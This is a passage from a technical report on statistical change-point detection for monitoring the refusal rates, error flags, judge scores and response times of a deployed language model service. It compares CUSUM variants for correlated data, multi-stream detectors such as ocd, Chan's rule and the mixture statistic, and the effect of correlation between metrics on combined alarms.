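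In Lee's simulations with φ = 0.5, this chart had an ARL of 10,200 against a target of 10,000. It detected a shift of two standard deviations after 14 hours, compared with 39 for Kim's CUSUM. For a shift of half a standard deviation it took 1,166 hours, compared with 180, because it doesn't accumulate evidence from one batch to the next. Running a CUSUM on the batch averages would fix that, but even the remaining correlation of 0.10 can cut a CUSUM's ARL by about half. Batching also delays alarms, because none can come before a batch ends, and with φ = 0.9 the batches have to be 58 hours long.

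Batching fails badly when the data are far from normal, because a batch long enough to remove most of the correlation may still be too short for its average to be normal. With exponentially distributed values and φ = 0.5, the batch chart's ARL was 1,449 instead of 10,000. For waiting times in a queue busy 30% of the time, its ARL was 408, while Kim's CUSUM, with the exact V, had an ARL of 9,236. The company's response-time metric probably resembles those waiting times more than it does normal data.

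### Thresholds from simulation and resampling

Simulation can replace the approximate formulas, and it can also allow for errors in the fitted model. Fan and colleagues set their thresholds this way:

1. Fit an autoregressive model to the reference period.
2. Simulate a long series from that model, with no change in it.
3. Re-estimate the model from the first part of the simulated series, using a stretch as long as the real reference period.
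4. Run the detector on the rest with the re-estimated model, and record the highest value of its statistic.
5. Repeat many times, and choose the threshold that only 5% of the recorded values exceed.

Step 3 is the most important because it gives each simulated operator the same kind of estimation error that the real operator has, which raises the threshold to account for that error. The resulting guarantee is on the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period, and it still assumes that the fitted model is close to the truth.

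Fan and colleagues applied the method to three telecommunications series of about 800,000 observations each, using 1,000 observations as the reference period. On the first series, their autoregressive detector reported 4,030 changes, compared with 889 for a detector that treated the data as independent, with its threshold raised to compensate. For changes that both found, the autoregressive detector's average delay was 1.9 observations, compared with 29.3 for the other. The gain in speed is impressive, but nobody knows how many of the 4,030 changes were real. The autoregressive detector raised an alarm about every 200 observations, and a model fitted to 0.1% of the data could easily miss slow variation that then sets off false alarms.

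A bootstrap resamples the reference data instead of relying on a model. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (Chatterjee and Qiu, 2009) uses one to set CUSUM thresholds for data that are not normal. The thresholds depend on how long ago the statistic was last at zero. With correlated data, resampling single hours destroys the serial correlation, as Song warns that shuffling does. The operator has to resample whole blocks of consecutive hours instead, and the results depend on the block length.

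Joining unrelated blocks removes the covariances across the joins. When φ = 0.5, this lowers V in the resampled series from 3 to 2.5 with 8-hour blocks and to 2.83 with 24-hour blocks. By the generalised Siegmund formula, a threshold meant to give an ARL of 10,000 hours would then give about 4,300 hours with 8-hour blocks and 7,500 with 24-hour blocks. Longer blocks would reduce the error further, but a 30-day reference period contains only 30 separate day-long blocks. Resampling also only rearranges the data from that period, which contains few of the rare runs of high values that cause a false alarm once in 10,000 hours.

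### Error flags and other yes-or-no data

A normal time-series model fits a stream of individual error flags poorly. Mousavi and Reynolds use a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a flag depends only on whether the previous answer was flagged. If p is the overall share of flagged answers and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring answers, the chance of a flag is p(1 − ρ) after a clean answer and p + ρ(1 − p) after a flagged one. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, these chances are 0.8% and 20.8%.

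Their CUSUM adds the log of the conditional likelihood ratio. To detect a rise from 1% to 2.5% with ρ = 0.2, the four possible increments are:

| Previous answer | Current answer | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | −0.012 |
| Clean | Flagged | 0.916 |
| Flagged | Clean | −0.015 |
| Flagged | Flagged | 0.056 |

A CUSUM for independent data adds 0.916 for every flag. The Markov version adds that much only for the first flag in a run, because another flag right after it is fairly likely even when nothing has changed. Condition (★) holds exactly. After a clean answer, for example, the expected ratio is 0.992 × (0.98/0.992) + 0.008 × 2.5 = 1.

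Mousavi and Reynolds compared this chart with the ordinary CUSUM for flags, after raising the ordinary chart's threshold so that both had an ARL of about 16,800 answers. With ρ = 0.2, the Markov chart detected a rise to 2.5% after 510 answers on average, and the ordinary chart after 626. With ρ = 0.05, the averages were 448 and 473. Modelling the dependence therefore helps modestly here, and when the correlation is weak, raising the threshold works nearly as well. The ordinary chart is faster in a severe failure. If 90% of answers suddenly have flags, it takes 7 answers and the Markov chart takes 28, because the Markov chart discounts long runs. At 2,000 requests an hour, this difference is less than a minute.

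The bigger risk for a language model's logs is that other people's requests come between the turns of a conversation. The estimated ρ would then be close to zero, and the Markov chart would in effect become the ordinary CUSUM, which ignores the dependence. The operator could instead condition each answer on the previous answer in the same conversation, and (★) would remain valid if the chain describes conversations well. Mousavi and Reynolds also assume that the change does not affect ρ and that there are enough reference data to ignore estimation error. The estimate of ρ relies on pairs of consecutive flags, which are rare when the flag rate is 1%.

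### Charts that do not assume a model

Several recent charts are designed to remove the correlation without choosing a time-series model. *A New Process Control Chart for Monitoring Short-Range Serially Correlated Data* (Qiu, Li and Li, 2020) describes a chart that removes the correlation only among observations since the CUSUM last returned to zero, because the CUSUM no longer depends on earlier ones. The chart does not assume a particular distribution, only that observations far apart in time are independent. In numerical studies, it performed well in a range of cases.

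Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven nonparametric control chart for multivariate serially correlated data monitoring*, also remove the correlation first. They then pass the result to a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and track it with a moving average over several metrics. They report that the method performed favourably in most of their scenarios.

Such charts remove the risk of choosing the wrong model, but they still require estimating the correlations from a reference period, and long memory violates their assumption that distant observations are independent. They also have the extra delay, because they remove correlation by subtracting what the recent past predicts. After a lasting shift, this subtraction removes most of the shift when φ is high.

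## Combining many metrics into one alarm

The simplest way to monitor all 40 of the company's metrics is to run one CUSUM on each and respond to the first alarm. Suppose the metrics are independent and each CUSUM has an ARL of 10,000 hours. If the run lengths are roughly geometric, the chance that at least one CUSUM raises a false alarm in a given hour is about 40 in 10,000. The first false alarm then comes after about 250 hours on average, so the company gets roughly three a month.

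Responding to the first of 40 alarms amounts to comparing the largest CUSUM with a threshold. If Wₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the log-scale CUSUM of metric k, this maximum rule raises an alarm when

max over k of Wₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ b.

To bring the overall ARL back to 10,000 hours, each CUSUM's ARL must rise to 400,000 hours. Detection delay rises proportionally much less. By Siegmund's approximation, it goes from 49 hours to 79 for a shift of half a standard deviation in one metric, and from 15 hours to 22 for a shift of one standard deviation.

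The threshold b = log 10,000 + log 40 ≈ 12.9 also provably gives an ARL of at least 10,000 hours. Before a change, the sum of the 40 Shiryaev–Roberts statistics grows by 40 per hour on average, and at an alarm at least one of them has reached 40 × 10,000, so the bound follows by the earlier argument. The metrics don't need to be independent of one another, as long as condition (★) holds for each metric given the history of all 40.

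### Sparse and dense changes

A sparse change moves only a few metrics, while a dense change moves many, often by so little that no single metric looks unusual. For example, the refusal rate alone might rise by 1.5 standard deviations, or all 40 metrics might rise by 0.24 standard deviations each. For independent normal metrics, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, which is about 1.125 per hour in both cases. An operator who knew which change to expect could therefore detect either one in about 7 hours with an ARL of 10,000.

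The maximum rule detects the sparse change in about 11 hours. It takes roughly 120 hours to detect the dense change, because each metric provides only 0.028 of evidence per hour and the rule uses one metric at a time. A single CUSUM on the average of the 40 metrics detects the dense change in about 7 hours, because the average has a standard deviation of 0.16 and the change moves it by 1.5 standard deviations. The same CUSUM takes about 170 hours to detect the sparse change, which moves the average by only 0.04.

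These figures assume that the operator tuned each CUSUM to the right shift and that all the metrics move in the same direction. Even so, neither rule detects both sparse and dense changes well. A statistic that detects sparse changes quickly has to discount small movements in the other metrics, so it is slow to detect a dense change, which consists entirely of small movements.

### Adding up the CUSUMs

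Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed raising an alarm when the sum of the individual CUSUMs is large:

Wₜ⁽¹⁾ + Wₜ⁽²⁾ + … + Wₜ⁽⁴⁰⁾ ≥ b.

Each CUSUM has its own floor at zero, so metrics that haven't changed cannot cancel the evidence from those that have. Mei proved that, for independent metrics, this rule asymptotically has the smallest possible detection delay, whichever subset of them changes.

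That result describes a limit in which the ARL grows and the number of metrics stays fixed, so it doesn't contradict the trade-off between sparse and dense changes. At realistic ARLs, the unaffected metrics contribute a lot of noise. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) approximates the baseline distribution of one CUSUM. If the CUSUM is designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, the chance that it exceeds a large value x is about 0.56e^(−x). If this were exact for all x, each CUSUM would average about 0.56 in the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The sum of 100 of them would then average 56, with a standard deviation of 9. The theorem becomes relevant only when log(ARL) is large compared with this background, but at an ARL of 5,000, log(ARL) is only 8.5.

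In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2013) simulated the sum rule with 100 metrics and needed a threshold of 88.5 for that ARL. A single shifted metric therefore has to add about 32 to the background total. When one metric shifted by one standard deviation, the sum rule took an average of 53 observations to detect the change, and a maximum rule took 25.5.

*Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) reports that the sum is also inefficient because each CUSUM is computed with its own starting time, which ignores the fact that all the affected metrics change at once. Separate starting times become an advantage when the changes are staggered, as when a broken search tool raises error flags first and complaints later. Chan simulated 100 metrics that changed one after another. For shifts of half a standard deviation,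 the sum rule took 20.7 observations to raise an alarm, and Chan's own rule, with its usual setting, took 23.0. For shifts of 1.3 standard deviations, the sum rule took 10.0 and Chan's rule took 8.0.

Ignoring small CUSUMs reduces the background noise. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, suggest three ways: drop every CUSUM below a cut-off c and add up the rest, subtract c from each CUSUM and add up the positive remainders, or add up only the r largest. With the second method and c = 3, the average background from the company's 40 metrics would fall from about 22 to about 1. The operator still has to choose c or r, which amounts to guessing how many metrics will change.

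### The mixture statistic

Xie and Siegmund make that guess explicit. Their statistic assumes that a change affects each metric with probability p₀. For a possible starting time s, let Zₖ be the sum of metric k's values from s to the present, divided by the square root of the number of values. In the baseline, Zₖ is standard normal. The mixture statistic is

max over s of Σₖ log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp((Zₖ⁺)²/2)),

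where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The term (Zₖ⁺)²/2 is the log of the generalised likelihood ratio for an increase in metric k.

With p₀ = 1, the statistic adds these terms in full. With p₀ = 0.1, a metric with Zₖ = 1 contributes 0.06 instead of 0.5, and one with Zₖ = 4 contributes 5.7 instead of 8. The formula therefore removes most of the weak evidence and keeps most of the strong evidence. Unlike Mei's sum, the statistic uses one starting time s for all the metrics. Like GLR, it has no recursion, so Xie and Siegmund search only the last 200 observations for a starting time.

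Xie and Siegmund report that detection is fairly insensitive to p₀, the assumed fraction of metrics that shift, and that a value somewhat too large does less harm than one too small. An operator who doesn't know how many metrics will shift can run two versions of the statistic with different values of p₀. With 400 metrics, Xie and Siegmund compared a single statistic with p₀ = 0.1 to a pair with p₀ = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.33, raising the pair's thresholds to offset the extra chance of a false alarm. When one metric shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair took 17.8 observations to detect the change and the single statistic took 23.3. When 160 metrics shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the pair took 12.3 and the single statistic 14.4.

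### The shortest possible delay

Chan derived how the shortest possible detection delay depends on the number of affected metrics, m, as the total number of metrics, N, goes to infinity. If m is well below log(ARL), the delay is roughly proportional to log(ARL)/m, so doubling m roughly halves it. If m is well above √(N log(ARL)), the first observation after the change can be enough to detect it. Between these two boundaries, the delay grows in proportion to log N. With 40 metrics and an ARL of 10,000, the boundaries are at about 9 and 19 affected metrics. These figures are only a rough guide, because 40 metrics is few for a large-N result and the theory omits constant factors.

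Chan's own rule reaches the optimal delay in all three ranges. It replaces each term of the mixture statistic with

log(1 + p₀(0.83 exp((Zₖ⁺)²/4) − 1)).

The divisor is 4 instead of 2 because Chan weights each metric according to the smallest detectable excess of high values, with p₀ equal to 1/√N or slightly more. In the baseline, the share of metrics with Zₖ above a high level w is about e^(−w²/2), and its random variation is about e^(−w²/4)/√N. An excess smaller than this variation cannot be distinguished from it. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (2023) later described another rule that achieves the lower bounds.

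The table compares average delays for 100 metrics, an ARL of about 5,000 and a shift of one standard deviation in the affected metrics. The first three rows come from Xie and Siegmund and the last from Chan. The maximum rule here uses generalised likelihood ratios instead of CUSUMs.

| Metrics affected | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 25.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
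| Sum of CUSUMs | 53.2 | 23.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chan's rule, p₀ = 0.1 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The first three rows of the table seem to count one observation too many. When all 100 metrics shift by one standard deviation, the mixture statistic with p₀ = 1 should average about 96 after a single observation. That is well above its threshold of 53.5, so its delay should be close to 1, but the reported delay is 2.0. As reported, Chan's rule is faster than the mixture everywhere. After subtracting one from the first three rows, the mixture is about as fast as Chan's rule or slightly faster, except when only one metric changes. With or without this correction, both are much better all-round choices than the maximum or the sum.

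### The ocd algorithm

Rules that search over past starting times have to store a window of data. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, designed an algorithm called ocd (online changepoint detection) that needs no window and adapts to both sparse and dense changes. They measure the size of a change by ϑ, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The operator supplies β, the smallest ϑ worth detecting. Every hour, the algorithm does the following:

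1. It updates several CUSUMs for each metric, each designed for a different shift. The shifts are positive and negative, and their sizes differ by factors of √2. For 40 metrics there are 14 per metric, and with β = 1 their sizes run from 0.05 to 0.40.
2. For each of these 560 CUSUMs, it records how many hours have passed since the CUSUM was last at zero. This number, the tail length t, is an estimate of how long ago the change happened.
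3. For each CUSUM, it also keeps the sum of every other metric over the same t hours. When the CUSUM returns to zero, the tail length and these sums do too.
4. It takes the largest of all the CUSUMs. This is the diagonal statistic, which responds to a change concentrated in one metric.
5. For each CUSUM, it squares the sums of the other 39 metrics, divides them by t and adds them up. The largest total is the dense off-diagonal statistic. A sparse version leaves out every metric whose sum is less than a√t in absolute value. With 40 metrics, the cut-off a is about 2.7 in practice.
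6. It raises an alarm if any of these three statistics reaches its threshold.

Suppose the refusal rate's CUSUM was last at zero 25 hours ago, and the other 39 metrics have all been 0.3 standard deviations above baseline since then. Each metric's sum over those 25 hours, divided by √25, averages 1.5, which is unremarkable for one metric. But the squares of the 39 results add up to 39 × (1 + 1.5²) = 127 on average, compared with 39 in the baseline, where the total has a standard deviation of about 9. Because the results are squared, decreases count as much as increases.

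The tail length depends only on the refusal rate. If the metrics are independent, choosing the 25 hours this way doesn't favour hours when the other metrics were high, so in the baseline their squared sums still follow a chi-squared distribution. The threshold for the off-diagonal statistics relies on this distribution.

The algorithm's memory use does not grow with time. For 40 metrics, it stores about 22,400 sums. This count grows roughly with the square of the number of metrics, so memory is not a problem for 40 metrics but could be for many thousands.

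### What ocd guarantees

The proofs cover a slightly modified version, ocd′, which uses between half and three-quarters of each tail for the off-diagonal statistics so that, after a change, the sums contain only post-change data. For 40 metrics and an ARL of at least 10,000 hours, Chen and colleagues' formulas give thresholds of about 18 for the diagonal statistic, 128 for the dense one and 143 for the sparse one.

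Chen and colleagues also prove that the chance of a false alarm within m hours is at most m/(4 × 10,000), which is 1.8% for 30 days. Their proof adds up the probabilities of a false alarm over all hours, metrics and shift sizes, so the resulting thresholds are higher than necessary. In practice they set the thresholds by simulating independent normal data.

The bounds on the delay show how it scales, not how many hours it lasts, because they contain an unspecified constant. If β is close to the true ϑ and the ARL is not extremely large, Lorden's worst-case delay is at most a constant times

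s log²(ep)/ϑ²,

where p is the number of metrics, e is the base of natural logarithms and s is roughly how many metrics carry most of the change. For the average over histories, the smaller of s and √p replaces s. The √p arises because a sum of p squared standard normal values has a standard deviation of √(2p). The change adds about ϑ² per hour to the dense statistic, so it takes on the order of √p/ϑ² hours to become visible, however many metrics share it. For 40 metrics, √p is about 6.

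Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 metrics with an ARL of 5,000. They kept ϑ at 1 and varied how many metrics shared the change, with random sizes and directions. The table gives the average delay of each statistic and of the three together.

| Metrics affected | Diagonal | Sparse off-diagonal | Dense off-diagonal | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6 | 47.4 | 74.4 | 39.1 |
| 10 | 69.7 | 52.4 | 72.6 | 50.4 |
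| 100 | 169.9 | 94.9 | 75.2 | 73.1 |

A different statistic is fastest in each row, and the combination is slightly faster still. Setting β four times too high or too low changed the combination's detection delay to 27.6 or 45.1, respectively, when one metric was affected. These errors had less effect when more metrics were affected.

The same study compared ocd with the earlier rules. To detect a change of size ϑ = 1 in five metrics, ocd took 46.9 observations, the mixture 47.3, Chan's rule 42.0 and Mei's sum 125.9. When the change affected all 100 metrics, the delays were 74.4, 89.6, 102.1 and 268.3, in the same order. The gap was widest for weak changes. With ϑ = 0.25 and five affected metrics, ocd took 584 observations and the mixture 2,147, because the mixture's window of 200 observations is too short to accumulate enough evidence.

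This comparison puts the older rules at a disadvantage, especially Mei's sum. Chen and colleagues tuned it to a shift of β/√100 in every metric, which is far too small when only five metrics change. They also ran the older rules separately for increases and for decreases, so when the affected metrics moved in random directions, each run could use only about half of them. The advantage of ocd would be smaller for an operator who knows that problems show up as more refusals, more errors and longer response times.

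Chen and colleagues also applied ocd to ground-motion data from 13 seismic stations near Parkfield, California, each recording in three directions. They filtered the 39 series, reduced them to 16 values per second and kept the residuals of a first-order autoregressive model to lessen the serial correlation. They estimated the baseline means and variances from four minutes of data. With the ARL set to one day, the dense off-diagonal statistic raised an alarm 9.8 seconds after a magnitude 1.47 earthquake about 50 km away. The fastest seismic waves need at least 8 seconds to travel that far, so most of the delay was travel time. The whole recording lasted just over 12 minutes, so it gives little evidence about false alarms. The earthquake was also a large change, judging by the β of 150 they used.

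### Later comparisons

*A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025) describes another detector that uses little memory. It checks only a set of possible past starting times for a change, whose distances from the present roughly double, and it updates the set so that it can reuse stored sums. After a year of hourly data, it checks fewer than 28 starting times. The detector satisfies a lifetime bound on false alarms, and its delay is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any number of affected metrics.

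Moen compared their own detector with ocd, the mixture, Chan's rule, Mei's sum and a recent likelihood-ratio method on 100 independent metrics, and set every threshold to give a 5% chance of a false alarm within 2,000 observations. All performed similarly except Mei's sum, which was much slower to detect large changes. Moen's detector, the mixture and the likelihood-ratio method appeared to do best when the detectors also had to estimate the baseline mean.

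Halme and Koivunen ran a similar comparison at an ARL of 1,000. The mixture, Chan's rule and ocd were fastest when one of 100 metrics changed. A CUSUM that estimates all the shifts from recent data and shrinks the estimates became more competitive as more metrics changed. Shrinking makes 100 noisy estimates more accurate overall, but it helps less when 99 of the true shifts are zero. So the choice among the better methods probably matters less to the company than whether their assumptions hold.

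### What the guarantees assume

Some of the methods above assume more about the data than others, but all of them assume independence over time in their standard form. *Adaptive Change Point Monitoring for High-Dimensional Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) relaxes most of the other assumptions. Its method estimates the baseline from a reference period and combines two statistics. The first uses squared differences between the means before and after a possible change, which suits changes spread across many metrics. The second uses sixth powers of those differences, so the largest ones dominate.

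In simulations with 50 independent metrics, the squared version detected a dense change in 95% of runs, the sixth-power version in 28% and the combination in 92%. The limit on false alarms holds asymptotically, even when the metrics are weakly correlated.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Baseline | Distribution | Independence over time | Independence between metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
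| Maximum of CUSUMs | ARL, exact | Known | Any known one | Required | Not required if the threshold includes log 40 |
| Sum of CUSUMs (Mei) | ARL | Known | Any known one | Required | Required |
| Mixture (Xie and Siegmund) | ARL, approximate | Known | Normal | Required | Required |
| Chan's rule | ARL, exact | Known | Normal | Required | Required |
| ocd′ (Chen and colleagues) | ARL and fixed period, exact | Known | Normal | Required | Required |
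| Grid-based detector (Moen) | Lifetime | Mean unknown, variance known | Normal | Required | Required |
| Combined powers (Wu and colleagues) | Fixed period, asymptotic | Estimated | Not necessarily normal | Required | Weak correlation allowed |

Proofs usually use independence between metrics to multiply 40 separate quantities together. For Chan's rule, the statistic is the log of a joint likelihood ratio for all the Zₖ if their joint density is the product of their individual densities. The chance that it reaches b for a given starting time and hour is then at most e^(−b). Summing this bound over all starting times and hours up to twice the target ARL, γ, gives a threshold of log(4γ² + 2γ). If the metrics are correlated, the product is the wrong joint density, and the bound can fail.

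Liu and colleagues bound the probability that a sum of CUSUMs is high by the expected value of an exponential of that sum. They then split this expected value into one factor per metric. Their general argument still holds when a metric is serially correlated, but only if the operator knows the long-run distribution of that metric's detection statistic.

It is riskier to assume a known baseline for 40 metrics than for one, because dense statistics add up the estimation errors across metrics. If the company estimates each mean from 720 independent hours, the errors raise the average of ocd's dense statistic from 39 to 39 × (1 + t/720) for a tail of t hours. The increase is negligible for a one-day tail, but a 30-day tail doubles the average to 78, more than four standard deviations too high.

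Liu and colleagues argue that assuming independence between metrics is less restrictive than it looks, because an operator can model how the metrics depend on one another and on their own past, then monitor the model's residuals. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the covariances from reference data and transforming the metrics so that they are uncorrelated. For 40 metrics, that means estimating 780 covariances within the same hour, without counting those across hours, and the false-alarm guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

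## What correlation between metrics does to a combined alarm

Correlation between metrics affects some combined alarms much more than others. An alarm based on the largest of 40 statistics stays within its false-alarm limit however the metrics depend on one another, but an alarm based on their sum can exceed its limit by a large factor. Transforming the metrics so that they are uncorrelated fixes this problem, but the company then has to estimate all the correlations, and some shifts become much harder to detect.

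### The union bound

Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm within 30 days. It can set each metric's CUSUM so that the chance of a false alarm from that metric is at most 5%/40, or 0.125%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall chance is at most 5%. This is the union bound, also known as the Bonferroni correction. It holds for any correlation between the metrics, at the same hour or at a lag, because it uses only the 40 separate probabilities.

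If condition (★) holds, the chance that one CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic reaches A within 720 hours is at most 720/A. A threshold of 720/0.00125 = 576,000, or b = 13.3 on the logarithmic scale, therefore keeps this chance to at most 0.00125. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) uses the same rule for 100 metrics, 400 observations and a 5% limit, which gives a threshold of 800,000.

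Average run lengths do not combine in this way. For example, one of 40 monitors, picked at random, could raise a false alarm in the first hour while the others wait until hour 10,256. Each monitor would have an ARL of about 10,000 hours, yet the company would be certain to get a false alarm in the first hour. To rule this out, Dandapanthula and Ramdas require (★) to hold for each metric given the history of all the metrics. For the 30-day bound, it is enough for (★) to hold for each metric given its own history, because each of the 40 probabilities concerns only one metric.

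The union bound's limit on combined false alarms depends on each metric's own guarantee holding. If half of each metric's excess carries over to the next hour and k = 0.5, the generalised Siegmund formula gives each CUSUM an ARL of about 940 hours at this threshold, instead of at least 576,000. With 40 such metrics, the first false alarm would probably come within a day or two.

The bound also becomes more conservative as the correlation grows. If all 40 metrics were copies of one another, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.125% rather than 5%, and the company would be accepting longer delays than the 5% limit requires. The shortfall is smaller with realistic correlations. *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (Dey, 2021) simulated 100 one-sided tests with a combined limit of 5%. The chance of a false alarm was 4.6% when every pair had correlation 0.1, 2.7% at 0.5 and 1.5% at 0.7.

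*Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (Das and Bhandari, 2019) proved that, for very large numbers of tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most α(1 − ρ), where α is the intended limit and ρ is the pairwise correlation. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) proved that this chance falls to zero as the number of tests grows, for any positive ρ. But it falls extremely slowly, and Dey mentions 100 million tests as the scale at which it gets close to zero. With 40 metrics and a correlation of 0.1, the company loses very little by using the union bound.

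### Why sums go wrong

The variance of a sum of 40 standardised metrics is 40 plus the sum of the correlations over all 1,560 ordered pairs. If every pair has correlation 0.1, the variance is 40 + 156 = 196. The standard deviation is then 14, which is 2.2 times the 6.3 that independence would give. An operator who assumes independence would set a one-sided three-sigma limit at 19.0, which is only 1.36 true standard deviations above the mean. The sum exceeds this limit in 8.8% of hours instead of 0.135%. Even without serial correlation, the average run length (ARL) falls from 741 hours to 11.

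| Correlation of every pair | Standard deviation of the sum | Hours above the three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 0.135% |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.55% |
| 0.05 | 10.9 | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 8.8% |
| 0.3 | 22.5 | 20% |

Correlations too small to notice in a plot of two metrics can still cause many false alarms in the combined alarm, because their effects add up over all the pairs. The false alarm rate therefore rises with the number of metrics. With 400 metrics and a correlation of 0.1, the sum exceeds its limit in about 32% of hours.

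Negative correlations reduce the variance of a plain sum, but correlation of either sign increases the variance of a sum of squares, such as ocd's dense statistic. For 40 independent normal metrics, the sum of squares averages 40 and exceeds 72 in 0.135% of hours. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, it exceeds 72 in about 1% of hours.

For a plain sum, the company can account for correlation by measuring the sum's standard deviation in the reference period, without estimating any correlations. *Change points in high dimensional settings* (Aston and Kirch, 2014) shows that retrospective tests on a fixed weighted sum keep their error rate under any dependence between the series. In the paper's simulations with 200 series, a test that added up squared statistics as if the series were independent lost control of its error rate as a shared factor grew stronger.

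The corrected limit makes detection slower. The earlier dense change shifts the average of the 40 metrics by 1.5 standard deviations of that average if the metrics are independent, but by only 0.68 if every pair has correlation 0.1. At an ARL of 10,000 hours, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of about 7 hours in the first case and 29 hours in the second.

### Hotelling's statistic and whitening

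Harold Hotelling introduced the T² statistic, which takes the correlations into account, in 1931 and applied it to quality control in the 1940s. If x is the vector of the hour's metrics, μ their baseline mean and Σ their covariance matrix, then

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two standardised metrics with correlation ρ, T² is (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²)/(1 − ρ²). Suppose two judge scores have correlation 0.8. If both are 2 standard deviations above baseline, T² is 4.4, which baseline data exceed in 11% of hours. If one is 2 standard deviations above and the other 2 below, T² is 40, which would almost never happen by chance. A sum of squares that ignored the correlation would be 8 in both cases.

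Another way to calculate T² is to whiten the metrics first, by multiplying x − μ by Σ^(−1/2). This gives uncorrelated combinations of the metrics, each with variance 1, and T² is the sum of their squares. The operator can also feed the whitened values to a CUSUM or to the methods of the previous section. If the metrics are normally distributed, the whitened values are independent, as those methods require. Whitening within each hour does not remove serial correlation, however.

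After whitening, the strength of a shift depends on its direction as well as its size. If the metrics have covariance matrix Σ and shift by a vector δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ/2. When all 40 metrics have pairwise correlation 0.1, an equal shift in every metric has 4.9 times less divergence than under independence, so detecting it takes roughly five times as long. A shift that raises 20 metrics and lowers the other 20 by the same amount has 11% more divergence than under independence. With a correlation of 0.3, the equal shift has 12.7 times less divergence and the balanced one has 43% more.

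Because of this, a larger change can be harder to detect. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T-2 Control Chart*, simulated two metrics whose noise had correlation 0.9. The T² chart took 66 observations on average to raise an alarm when one metric shifted by half a standard deviation, and 234 when both shifted by that amount. The company could therefore be slow to detect a new judge version that lowers all ten judge scores together, because this looks much like an ordinary hour in which the scores happen to be low.

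Wu and Wu (2022), in *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream with Cross-Sectional Dependence*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They simulated ten metrics with a shared random factor and designed two versions of a multivariate EWMA chart for an ARL of 1,000. One assumed the metrics were independent, and the other used the true covariance matrix. The change, a common shift of half a standard deviation, came after 100 observations. The results below are for a chart that gives each new observation a weight of 0.05.

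| Pairwise correlation | ARL, correlation ignored | ARL, whitened | Delay, correlation ignored | Delay, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,055 | 1,036 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| 0.1 | 776 | 1,080 | 15.1 | 23.5 |
| 0.3 | 309 | 1,052 | 16.2 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 216 | 1,019 | 16.3 | 58.3 |

The version that ignored the correlation had misleadingly short delays. At a correlation of 0.5, it raised a false alarm before the change in 54% of runs, compared with 7% for the whitened version.

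Most of the lost speed would occur even without whitening, because when a shift follows the same pattern as the metrics' ordinary joint movements, the data contain little evidence to tell the two apart. In Aston and Kirch's simulations, every method performed poorly on such shifts, including one given both the covariance matrix and the direction of the change. When the shift was at right angles to the shared factor, a weighted sum in the correct direction worked well whether or not it accounted for the dependence.

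An operator who doesn't know the direction of a change has good reason to use T². Li, Qiu and Li (2017), in *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T^2 Test for High-Dimensional Means*, considered tests that multiply the data by some power of Σ and then add up the squares of the results. Under certain conditions, T² with the true inverse covariance is the most powerful of these tests. If the operator knows the direction, a single weighted sum of the metrics can do better, and the best weights are Σ⁻¹δ. According to Aston and Kirch's theory, the smallest change such a sum can detect is smaller by a factor on the order of the fourth root of the number of metrics. For 40 metrics that is about 2.5, ignoring constants. The company could therefore run T² for unforeseen changes and add a weighted sum for a new judge version.

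### Estimating the covariance matrix

For 40 metrics, Σ contains 40 variances and 780 covariances. Small errors in estimating them can become large errors in the inverse of Σ, which gives the most weight to the combinations of metrics that seem to vary least. Suppose the metrics are independent with variance 1, and the reference period has 100 independent hours. The eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of uncorrelated combinations of the metrics, are then all 1, but those of the estimated matrix range from about 0.14 to 2.7. T² therefore multiplies the square of the combination with the smallest estimated variance by about 7 instead of 1.

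When Σ is estimated from 100 reference hours, T² averages about 69 in new baseline data instead of 40, close to the limit of 72 that would apply if Σ were known. For independent normal observations, an exact limit based on the F distribution accounts for the estimation error, but it is more than twice as high, which makes shifts harder to detect. With 720 independent hours, T² averages about 42.5, and the problem is modest. With 40 hours or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

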